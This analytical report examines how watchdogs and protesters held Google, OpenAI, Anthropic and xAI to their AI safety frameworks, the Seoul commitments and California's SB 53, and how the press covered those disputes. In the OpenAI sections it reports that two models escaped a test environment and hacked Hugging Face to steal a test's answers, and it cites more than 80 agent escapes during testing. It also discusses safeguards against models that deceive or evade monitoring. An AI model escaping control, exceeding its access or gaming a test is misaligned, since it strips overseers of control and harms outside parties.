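On 12 February 2026, Google updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. The Midas Project thought this jump called for new safety tests under Google's own policy. In the version of the policy then in force, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind promised further evaluation when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", as Gallagher quotes it.

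The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. When the group followed up, Google said it had also run "additional safety evaluations" and that these showed the model was safe enough to release. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card.

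Gallagher concludes that the updated Deep Think had probably been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro all along, which would mean that users had an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor. The dates, the scores and Google's replies are not in doubt, but Gallagher inferred which model was behind Deep Think, and signals this with the words "suggesting" and "appear".

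The inference is probably right. Google is unlikely to have built, tested and documented a new model in the week after the update, so Gemini 3.1 Pro must have been nearly ready on 12 February. That model would explain the jump in the score. However, Deep Think gets more computing time than the standard model, so some of the gap between the two scores comes from the mode itself. A comparison with the previous version of Deep Think would have been fairer.

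If Gallagher is right, Google's first reply got a basic fact wrong, which is worse than publishing a model card a week late. The reply would still be wrong if Google said that it regards both models as Gemini 3, because the spokesperson specifically mentioned the older model. Google could base that defense on Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), which calls the newer model "the next iteration in the Gemini 3 series".

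Even if Gallagher is wrong, Google's first reply is hard to reconcile with its earlier treatment of Deep Think. Google had published a separate model card for Deep Think 2.5. When it launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it held back the Deep Think version for further safety testing, as the Center for AI Safety noted. Google evidently did not think then that testing the standard model was enough.

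None of this proves that Google broke its framework. The Midas Project had asked about publication, but the promise it cited was to evaluate a changed model. If Google ran suitable tests before 12 February, as its second reply implies, it kept that promise and commitment I of the Seoul text, on assessing risks before deployment. But Google did not tell the group which tests it had run, so nobody outside the company could check. Whether Google had run suitable tests also had some legal importance by then, because California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to follow their published frameworks.

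The dispute was over whether the updated Deep Think counted as a new model. PauseAI's definition of deployment would not have settled it, because the updated version was plainly in use.

### When Google has to test a changed model again

Google published the first version of its framework four days before the Seoul summit and has replaced it three times since, in February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. The April version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets out in more detail when a changed model needs new tests:

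1. Before Google first releases a new frontier model outside the company, it carries out a full assessment of the model's dangerous capabilities.
2. When it finishes a further round of post-training, the later stage of training that refines a model's behaviour, it checks whether the new version is materially more capable. It looks at evidence such as the model's size, its origin and its scores on general benchmarks.
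3. If the version is more capable, Google considers whether the gain could "materially undermine the justification" for treating the model's risks as acceptable. It may run lighter versions of its danger tests to find out.
4. It repeats the full assessment only if it believes that the gain could do so.

The third step loosens the rule significantly. The version that The Midas Project quoted in February had a single condition, a meaningful gain in capability, which an outsider could judge from a benchmark score. Under the current rule, Google could agree that a model's score had more than doubled and still decide that its earlier safety case held. An accusation like the one over Deep Think would be much harder to make today, because it would depend on a judgment that Google makes in private.

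The new wording is defensible because a model can improve a great deal at visual puzzles without getting any better at helping someone make a weapon, and repeating every test after every update would take time away from more useful safety work. There is no evidence that Google changed the rule because of the February dispute, though it did so only two months later.

The current framework also contains a better argument for Google's first reply than the one the spokesperson gave. Google writes that when it tests a model, it tries to allow for the extra computing power and other aids that later products will probably use. If the tests of Gemini 3 Pro allowed for something as strong as the updated Deep Think, they would have covered it, provided that Deep Think was running on Gemini 3 Pro.

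In April, Google also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, a lower set of thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and another covers a model's ability to get around basic oversight. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a member of the Centre for the Governance of AI, welcomed these thresholds and judged the update an improvement overall. It mainly criticized Google for still relying on its own judgment and for promising to involve outside experts only "as needed", without explaining when that would be or what they would see. Google also does not specify who inside the company can block a release.

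Google also changed how it writes about its competitors. Under the February 2025 version, Google's adoption of some protections could depend on whether others adopted them. In the overview of the current version, Google makes the milder claim that such protections will work for society only if all relevant companies provide them. But when Google decides whether a risk is acceptable, it may count the added risk of releasing its own model as low if a rival's public model is equally capable and has few safeguards.

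That reasoning is a defensible way to measure how much danger one more model adds, but it fits poorly with commitment IV. Google can probably build the comparison into its own thresholds without breaking the commitment, though those thresholds could then move when another company behaves badly.

According to the analysis, the April version was the first that Google released without a press release. The same day, Google did update the post by Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) that had announced the previous version.

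### Experimental and limited releases

Google's framework now requires the company to assess a new model before its "first external deployment", with no exception for models labelled experimental or preview. If this rule had been in force in March 2025, Google would have had to finish a full assessment of Gemini 2.5 Pro before offering the experimental version to the public. The testing requirement now comes close to using PauseAI's definition of deployment, and also covers some releases that are not open to the public.

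A footnote allows Google to skip the full assessment for a low-risk release, "e.g. to a small number of trusted testers", if its internal reviewers find the remaining risk acceptable. Google may do this even if the model has reached one of the danger thresholds, but for the higher thresholds it must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the release is safe.

Google made much more use of limited releases in autumn 2026. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported on 30 September that the company was withholding Argon from the public for the time being. The first users were approved security organisations in the Fairwind Program. Zorz's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reported that these organisations got the model without the cyber guardrails that would normally stop it helping with attacks.

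Google released Argon to the public on 13 October, when *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Two hours later, Google published a post on the model's safety, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). The long safety report probably came out the same day, though its cover gives only the month. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page dates Argon's model card 13 October, but that may be the date of an update.

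By PauseAI's definition, Google deployed Argon on 13 October and reported on time. A stricter critic could count from 30 September and find a delay of up to 13 days. That view has some merit, since the first users had a more dangerous version of the model than the public ever got. But those users were few and Google had vetted them, unlike the millions of people who could use the "experimental" Gemini 2.5 Pro. It is also unclear whether Google relied on the footnote for Argon or completed the full assessment first, and security firms using a model for real work may not count as "testers".

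Google took the same approach with Carbon on 28 October. Franzen (2026), in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*, reported that Google had limited it to selected defenders in the Fairwind Program and had not yet released a technical report. A wider release would come "as soon as possible", after Google collected feedback and worked on the guardrails. Google's list of model cards still had no entry for Carbon after an update on 5 November. This is consistent with what PauseAI asked for, because the public could not use the model, but outside readers had benchmark scores for one of the world's strongest models and no safety results.

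Google's staff already had Carbon. Franzen quotes Varun Mohan, who leads Google's coding tool Antigravity, saying that people had "really enjoyed using it internally". Zach Stein-Perlman had objected in 2025 that the campaign ignored internal use. Google's current framework partly covers it by requiring a review before high-risk internal uses of a model that has reached certain thresholds for automating AI research or evading oversight. Google does not apply the same rule to a model's ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks, for which it considers background checks and access restrictions on staff sufficient.

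### What Google promises to publish

Google's practice has improved more than its promises. In the framework's disclosure section, Google mainly promises to inform governments. If a model reaches a critical threshold and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", Google will "aim to share relevant information" with the appropriate authorities. That information may include test results and plans for reducing the risk, subject to confidentiality. Google "may also consider" telling other outside organisations.

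A model would not trigger this undertaking if it stayed below a critical threshold, or if it reached one but had adequate protections. Yet these are the models Google is most likely to release, and the ones PauseAI wanted reports on.

Google wrote in the February 2026 progress report that it publishes "model cards and other reports" as part of its launch process, but it gave no deadline and did not promise a card with every model. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* suggested that Google could follow Anthropic, which had committed to publishing reports on the overall risk from its models. PauseAI asked for much less. Google could have met the request with one sentence setting a maximum time between making a model publicly available and publishing its safety results. Based on its record since August 2025, it could have set that limit at a few days.

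## Campaigns of 2026 that cite company policies, state law or no pledge

Several campaigns in 2026 made little or no use of the Seoul commitments. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework, which California law now requires it to follow. Critics accused Anthropic of abandoning a promise in its policy, and demonstrators demanded a pause in AI development regardless of what companies had promised.

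### OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026. It was the first model that the company treated as "High" for cybersecurity, the lower of the two danger levels in its safety framework. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no definitive evidence that the model had such dangerous hacking skills, but could not rule them out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's tests.

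The Midas Project accused OpenAI of omitting safeguards that the framework requires at this level. Nolan (2026) reported the accusation for Fortune on 10 February in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The safeguards are meant to protect against misalignment, which here means a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do.

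The dispute is about one row of a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In the column listing safeguards for High cyber capability, OpenAI wrote that it would require "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment", without further conditions. The neighbouring column lists dangers, including that a model could get around OpenAI's monitoring and other controls, but only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

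OpenAI argued that the condition in the dangers column also applies to the safeguard. In the system card, it called its wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify the intended meaning in future versions. Because it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, it concluded that the framework did not require the safeguards.

This reading has some basis, because the safeguard seems meant to address a danger that needs both abilities. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI requires a report on misalignment safeguards when a model has long-range autonomy and reaches High in any category. That rule would be partly redundant if High cyber capability were enough by itself. But the rule also shows that OpenAI knew how to make a safeguard depend on long-range autonomy, and it did not do so in the cybersecurity row.

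Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. Gallagher says that Zvi Mowshowitz and the AI writer Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. Their reading is more convincing, because someone who read the framework before OpenAI explained it would almost certainly have taken the safeguard to be unconditional.

Even on OpenAI's reading, its evidence was weak. The company acknowledged that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked this ability, since a less advanced predecessor had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The system card also reports that testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model kept making progress on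 difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. The testers were experts using the model as a tool, so this doesn't prove that it could run an attack alone.

OpenAI also handled uncertainty inconsistently. It treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it could not rule out the danger, but it was willing to do without the misalignment safeguards because it had no evidence of long-range autonomy.

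If the requirement applied, OpenAI had not met it. The company monitored its staff's use of the model, but wrote that it did so after the fact and that this would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report. The requirement covers internal use, not public release, although news coverage focused on the release. OpenAI could perhaps have argued that its own use was not "large-scale", but its published defence was based on autonomy.

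### How SB 53 makes a broken framework a legal matter

The dispute continued because California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The law requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the framework requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

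The law also fills several gaps in the Seoul text that had weakened the case against Google.

| Subject | Seoul commitments | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Following the framework | A voluntary promise | A legal duty |
| Changing the framework | Explain the change and the reasons, with no deadline | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days |
| Safety report on a new model | No deadline | Before the model's deployment or at the same time |
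| Meaning of deployment | Undefined | Making a model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it |
| Outside testers | Explain "how, if at all" they take part | Summarise the extent of their involvement |

If SB 53 had been in force in March 2025, Google probably could not have used the label "experimental" to launch Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without a report. PauseAI's third demand still goes further than the law, which does not require a company to name its testers or say when they worked.

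A company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is. Only the state's attorney general can sue, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). The Midas Project therefore could not sue OpenAI under SB 53, but it could address its complaint to the attorney general.

An earlier version of the bill set the maximum penalty at $10 million. An analysis by the California Assembly records the reduction to $1 million and a new exception for misleading statements that a company made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. Gallagher points out that $1 million is a weak deterrent for a company valued at $730 billion. The harm to OpenAI's reputation from an official finding would probably matter more.

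OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53. Its claim that the wording was ambiguous could help it against a charge of making misleading statements, because the law has a good-faith exception for that charge. The exception does not cover the separate duty to comply with the framework. A court would still have to decide what the framework required, and it might be more open to OpenAI's reading than the company's critics were.

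Tyler Johnston thought a violation would be "especially embarrassing" because the law only requires a company to follow a plan it chooses itself, and can change when necessary, and to be honest about that plan. OpenAI could have rewritten the sentence before it began using the model. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and there is no public sign of a ruling on GPT-5.3-Codex.

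### The Hugging Face attack and California's lawsuit

The Midas Project renewed its accusation in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) quoted Johnston as saying that the attack clearly showed long-range autonomy, "so where are the safeguards now".

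Johnston and Calvin also made the more serious charge that at least one of the models appeared to have reached the framework's "Critical" level, at which OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. Johnston conceded that the wording left room for doubt. One way to reach the level is to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems, and the attack may not have involved the most severe kind. The other way is to devise and carry out a new strategy against a well-protected target when given only a general goal. That fits the attack better, but people could disagree about how new the strategy was and how well protected Hugging Face was.

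OpenAI did not tell Fortune whether the models were Critical, but promised a technical report after a review. Fortune described the framework as a voluntary commitment, not a legal requirement. OpenAI had chosen to adopt it, but by July California law required large developers to follow the frameworks they published.

The promise to halt closely resembles commitment IV of the Seoul text, which OpenAI signed. In Fortune's report, the critics cited only OpenAI's framework. The framework was the better choice because it defines the level that triggers the promise, while the Seoul text leaves each company to define that level.

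On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta accused the company of misleading the public about its safety practices and endangering people by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. The unfair competition law prohibits "unlawful" business practices, so a breach of SB 53 could form part of such a case.

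Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that California wants court orders, the surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reported OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit seemed to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified.

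Unlike The Midas Project, which relies on published documents, the state had the power to demand information. OpenAI told the state's investigators about more than 80 occasions when AI agents escaped its control in tests, but it had made only 27 public, according to Xinhua's summary of the complaint. Bonta's office announced its investigation in September, after the attack, and there is no evidence that The Midas Project's February complaint prompted it.

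### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's critics wanted it to follow a policy that the company had since rewritten. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes this sentence. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the promise covered both development and deployment.

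Anthropic dropped the general promise in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. In it, the company separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic argued that the overall danger depends on every developer, so if one pauses while others carry on with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive had told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors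 are blazing ahead".

Gallagher quotes another reason for dropping the promise, from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy. Karnofsky said the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a very expensive slowdown. He did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. His point is a good argument against letting a company judge its own models, but it supports outside testing at least as well as it supports dropping the promise.

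The new policy still contains narrower promises to delay. They apply to highly capable models, which Anthropic defines as those that could compress two years of past AI progress into one.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk.
- If every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are as good.

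Neither promise applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which is probably when a pause would hurt Anthropic most. Anthropic also promised to report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. These reports could give critics more material than the old policy did, but they only require Anthropic to explain its decisions, not to pause.

Chris Painter, METR's policy director, had reviewed an early draft. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), he told TIME that the change showed Anthropic "believes it needs to shift into triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping pace with the technology. Gallagher considered Anthropic's case the most important of the four The Midas Project had examined, because current laws could not address it.

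SB 53 did not stop the change, because Anthropic had published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy the law shortly before the law took effect. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. Anthropic says it wants to keep its main policy focused on the gravest dangers, which it defines differently from the statute. That is a fair reason to have two documents, but it also meant that the promise to pause was never in the one the law enforces.

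### Whether the rewrite broke the Seoul commitments

The Seoul commitments allow a signatory's approach to "evolve" if it publicly explains the change and its reasons. Anthropic did this at length, so the rewriting itself was permissible. xAI, by contrast, removed its numerical limits four months later without giving reasons.

The content of the new policy is harder to reconcile with the pledge. Commitment IV, the promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous, has no exception for what competitors do. Anthropic now reserves the right to continue in some circumstances that the old policy ruled out. It could reply that its thresholds have also evolved and now take the rest of the industry into account. But commitment II requires a threshold at which a risk becomes intolerable. Under the new policy, Anthropic is to explain in its reports whether the benefits of its models justify the risks,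 so hardly any level of risk is intolerable in itself.

The argument depends on how much the word "approach" covers. If it covers the promise to stop, a signatory can avoid keeping any of the commitments by publishing a good explanation. The more natural reading is that companies may change how they keep the commitments but must still keep them. On that reading, Anthropic would break commitment IV if it went ahead with a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds. Publishing a policy that might allow this is not yet a breach, for the same reason that Google did not break its pledge by making some protections depend on its competitors.

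Critics would also need to check which version of the policy applied at the time. The changelog in a later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between April and July.

### Protests that demand a pause

On 20 October 2026, about two dozen people gathered outside an OpenAI office in San Francisco as part of a walkout in 50 American cities and college campuses. The organiser was Irreplaceable, a nonprofit that climate activists, civil rights leaders and trade unions launched in August. According to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026), the protesters demanded a pause in AI development so that the public and Congress could set rules for the technology. Their signs included "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers".

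None of this depends on a summit pledge. Irreplaceable said it wanted to "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI" and bring about federal legislation, so its main audience was Congress rather than the company whose office the protesters stood outside. A speaker may still have mentioned a broken promise. Marches had also taken place in San Francisco in March and July, and their organisers may have used different arguments, so the October rally can't show whether the year's street protests as a whole ignored the Seoul commitments.

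Protesters who demand a pause without citing a pledge don't have to argue about the meaning of "deployment" or "as appropriate", and they can target companies that never signed one. People who worry about jobs or water can join without reading a safety framework. But a company can dismiss the demand as something it never agreed to. OpenAI's promise to halt at the Critical level would have been an obvious one to cite at a rally outside its offices, though it covers far less than the protesters wanted.

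### The India summit and the remaining use of Seoul

It is unclear whether any campaign has invoked the commitments that companies made at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Gallagher's article, published at least a few weeks later, covers OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic but does not mention the summit. One article by one watchdog can't show that nobody else has invoked the commitments, though The Midas Project would have been one of the groups most likely to do so.

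Gallagher mentions Seoul, but mainly as background. The article explains that the major American companies promised world leaders that they would maintain and follow their safety frameworks, and then judges the companies by those frameworks. The charges against Google over Deep Think and against xAI over its limit on lying also rest on the companies' own frameworks. The Midas Project now seems to treat the summit pledge mostly as a reason why a company should have a framework and follow it.

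This change makes sense for a watchdog because a framework contains definite thresholds and safeguards, and in California an official can enforce it. But a company can weaken its framework, which leaves campaigners with nothing to quote. Gallagher therefore wants an independent body to write minimum standards, as a private board of experts writes American accounting rules under a federal regulator. That goes well beyond asking companies to keep their promises. Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites for the opposing view, argues that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to write good standards, and that SB 53 is arguably better for leaving the details to companies.

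The Seoul commitments would be most useful to campaigners in a case like Anthropic's, where a company has lawfully removed a promise from its own policy but has never withdrawn the similar one it made at the summit. Gallagher does not make that argument. Campaigners may need that argument more if they can no longer cite state law. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, and it proposed no federal requirement for companies to have safety frameworks.

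## Whether the campaigns changed press coverage

Journalists accused Google of breaking its promises over Gemini 2.5 Pro three months before PauseAI's protest, so the press did not get the idea from the campaign. The campaign mainly revived coverage after reporters had moved on to other stories, and made the Seoul commitments more prominent in it. In the xAI case, watchdogs mostly raised the issue before the press did.

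### Google's late report

The earliest accusation seems to be *Google breaks its promises*, an issue of the weekly AI newsletter Transformer published on 28 March 2025, three days after the launch. It pointed out that Google's announcement did not contain the word "safety", and quoted the White House and Seoul promises. Google had not replied to a request for comment by publication. The newsletter was hardly neutral, since it argued that only regulation would make companies behave responsibly, but there is no sign that a campaign group prompted the accusation.

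Fortune had Google's first statement by 2 April and published its own accusation a week later. PauseAI built its case on press reports. Its timeline cites Fortune's article and TechCrunch's interview with Google's head of product for Gemini. PauseAI's most definite charge, about commitment VIII, relies partly on a question Fortune had asked Google.

Descriptions of that exchange became harsher as it was retold. Nolan and Kahn wrote in April that Google's statement "failed to address questions" about government testing. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) says that Google "refused to answer", and the PauseAI letter says that it "refused to confirm" whether government agencies had taken part. Nolan, who had co-written the original article, then summarised the letter for Fortune as objecting to "Google's refusal to confirm" this. TIME kept to the milder description. Leaving a question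 out of an emailed statement is not quite the same as refusing to answer it.

By the summer, reporters were covering news that campaigners had created. PauseAI gave TIME the parliamentarians' letter before publication, and TIME's article that day included Google's disclosure about UK AISI. PauseAI's campaign had drawn on Fortune's unanswered question as evidence, and it gave journalists a reason to ask again.

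The letter also affected which promise the press wrote about, which is probably PauseAI's clearest influence on the content of the articles. In the spring, Transformer and Fortune had covered the White House commitments first and then Seoul. In August, TIME wrote only about Seoul, and Nolan mentioned the White House commitments briefly, among "several other pledges".

### xAI's deadline, model card and limit on lying

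The Midas Project noticed that xAI had missed its own deadline, and TechCrunch reported this the same day. In the autumn, The Information similarly reported AI Lab Watch's finding that Grok Code Fast 1 exceeded xAI's limit on dishonesty. Drew's article, *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, appeared the week California's governor signed SB 53.

By contrast, Nolan's July 2025 article on Grok 4's missing model card did not cite a campaign group. The main critic in the article was Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, who had called the lack of reporting "reckless" in a post on X. Dan Hendrycks, a director of the Center for AI Safety who advises xAI, told critics that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities but gave no results. xAI did not answer Fortune's questions about whether a model card existed.

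A reporter covering a launch can easily notice a missing model card, because competitors usually publish one. Very few people would notice that three months had passed since xAI published a draft, or that a figure in one document exceeded a limit in another. Watchdogs probably add most to coverage in cases like these, where someone has to keep track of the documents.

Watchdog reports do not always get news coverage. The Midas Project's February 2025 report card seems to have led to reposts of its press release, including one in the Journal of Cyber Policy, but no original news article. The Seoul promises got some attention that month. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* said the summit had "ignored them entirely", a criticism of the event rather than of the companies that had missed its deadline.

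### The articles on each case

Two trade publications also covered the Google case. Techstrong's *Lacking AI safety net, some powerful models come with trust issues* (April 2025) discussed Google together with OpenAI, which had just released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. MLex's *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers* (2025) summarised the parliamentarians' letter.

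The table lists articles that web searches found about the two companies, excluding reposts and rewrites. "Not established" means the available evidence doesn't show whether the article mentions the summit pledge.

| Date in 2025 | Outlet | Subject | Where the summit pledge appears | What prompted the article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 March | Transformer | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Body; the headline mentions "promises" | The launch |
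| 3 April | TechCrunch | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not established | The launch |
| 9 April | Fortune (Nolan and Kahn) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Headline and body | The missing model card |
| 17 April | Fortune (Kahn and Nolan) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Body, without naming Seoul | Google's first model card |
| Late April | Techstrong | Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 | Not established | The missing reports |
| 13 May | TechCrunch | xAI's framework | Body | The Midas Project's blog post |
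| 27 June | Islington Tribune | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Body | PauseAI's planned protest |
| 4 July | Islington Tribune (Loubser) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Body | The protest |
| 17 July | Fortune (Nolan) | Grok 4 | Body | The missing model card |
| 29 August | TIME | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Opening sentence | The parliamentarians' letter |
| 29 August | Fortune (Nolan) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Body | The parliamentarians' letter |
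| 1 September | MLex | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Headline and summary | The parliamentarians' letter |
| About 30 September | The Information (Drew) | Grok Code Fast 1 | Not established; the headline cites xAI's own policy | AI Lab Watch's finding |

The list is certainly incomplete. It likely misses broadcasts, paywalled articles and coverage in other languages. It probably also misses some reports of the protest, since PauseAI's protest page has a section for media coverage.

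Seven of the eight articles from May onwards followed an action by a campaign group or watchdog. The true proportion is probably lower, because searches for news about a campaign tend to find articles that mention it. The gap in coverage of Google's pledge is more informative. The list has five articles on the pledge in about a month, then none for two months, until PauseAI announced its protest. Google had published its technical report by then, and most newspapers would have had little reason to return to the subject without the protest and the letter.

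### Whether reporters raise the pledge without prompting

Nolan's article on Grok 4 is the best evidence that the campaigns changed press coverage. It cites the Seoul commitments against xAI, whose model card for Grok 4 was missing, and notes that the company had not signed the White House commitments. Nolan writes that xAI "appears to be breaking from industry standards", but not that it broke the Seoul pledge. The article came out 17 days after PauseAI's protest, but Nolan had already written about Google's promises in April, so the protest is not needed to explain the article.

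Fortune's coverage of GPT-4.1 suggests that the letter had a small effect. In April, Kahn and Nolan described Google's delay as an apparent violation of its promises, but mentioned OpenAI's missing report for GPT-4.1 only as an example of a company "seemingly retreating on AI safety". In August, Nolan's article about the letter cited GPT-4.1 as an example of how companies "sign these pledges and then appear to pull back". TIME also cited OpenAI's Deep Research and Grok 4 as cases where companies seemed to flout safety commitments. The letter was about Google, but both articles used it to measure other developers against the same standard.

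In 2026, news articles more often cited standards other than the summit pledges. In September, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported The Midas Project's complaint that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control. The story again came from a watchdog, but the headline was about state law. Axios used the phrase "safety pledges" in a July headline, but it was reporting the view of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, who accused companies of "moving the goalposts".

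These are only a few examples from a year with many model releases. To find out whether reporters now raise the pledge unprompted, someone would have to sample the launch coverage of every major model since 2025 and compare the cases where the safety report was missing. Google may have few such cases, because it has usually published its model cards on time since August 2025.

Beatrice Nolan wrote or co-wrote four of the thirteen articles in the table, as well as Fortune's reports on OpenAI's safeguards in February and July 2026. Some of the press's apparent interest in safety promises may be one reporter's interest.

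### Mistakes about the summit and the pledge

TIME and Nolan dated the Seoul summit to February 2024, three months too early. Fortune had given the correct month in April and again in July. The letter gives only the year, so it was not the source of the error. TIME published first, and its description of the pledge is so similar to Nolan's that Nolan probably relied on it. Telecomlive's *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety pledge in UK*, a short rewrite, repeated the date and described the 60 lawmakers as "over half a dozen", although its headline had "60-plus". TechCrunch had already confused the Seoul and Paris summits in its article on xAI.

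A wrong date barely affects the accusation, but some of the other mistakes make Google look worse. MLex wrote that Google had released the model "without a safety evaluation", while the letter's complaint was that Google had released it without a safety evaluation report. The omission changes the accusation from publishing a report late to failing to test the model, which Google had denied doing. Nolan wrote that Google's longer report appeared "months after the full version was released", but both came out in June.

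TIME and Nolan also wrote that signatories had promised to "publicly report" their risk assessments. In AGORA's copy of the text, "publicly report" applies to a model's capabilities, limitations and suitable uses. Commitment VII covers information about risk assessments, with an exception for sensitive details.

Nolan and Kahn handled the text most carefully. They quoted the exception to the public transparency promise at length, kept the words "if at all" in commitment VIII, and explained that the US government was the one entitled to see the information Google withheld. Transformer quoted the promise without the exception and stated the breach as fact in its headline.

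The local coverage was the least precise. Loubser wrote that the promises included "full transparency including government involvement", which closely follows the wording on PauseAI's protest page. No company promised that at Seoul. Loubser attributed the accusation to PauseAI but described the promises as fact, so readers could not tell that the wording was the campaigners' paraphrase.

By August the campaigners were quoting the pledge more carefully than the press. None of the three reports on the letter includes its qualifier "as appropriate" about outside testing. The omission matters less in TIME and Fortune, because they described only the duty to explain outsiders' role, which TIME fairly paraphrased as "if and how".

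The accusation was mainly that Google had published late. The most important fact that Transformer, Fortune and TIME left out is that the Seoul text sets no deadline for a report on a particular model. Google's spokespeople did not mention this either in the statements that the articles quote. A reader would reasonably have assumed that the pledge required a report at launch.

### Effects on public opinion

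The articles contain almost no evidence of how the public responded. Loubser reported that hundreds of people had joined PauseAI's calls since its two-man protest in 2023, and quoted Joseph Miller saying that people were "really getting energised". Miller's remark may be true of the people he meets, but it is little evidence of how others responded.

A survey experiment could directly measure how coverage of the protest affects people's views. Researchers would randomly show some people a report of the protest and others an unrelated story, then ask both groups about Google and AI regulation. They could also vary the accusation to see whether a broken promise persuades people more than a warning about extinction. Even a large effect might mean little in practice if few people saw the real coverage, and ten of the thirteen articles in the table appeared in business, technology or trade publications.

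## Whether the campaigns changed what developers do

PauseAI's letter probably got Google to say who had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, and The Midas Project may have led xAI to finish its safety framework sooner. There is no good evidence that any of the campaigns made a developer hold back a model. European regulation explains some of the larger changes, such as Google publishing model cards sooner, at least as well as the campaigns do.

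### What each company did after the accusation

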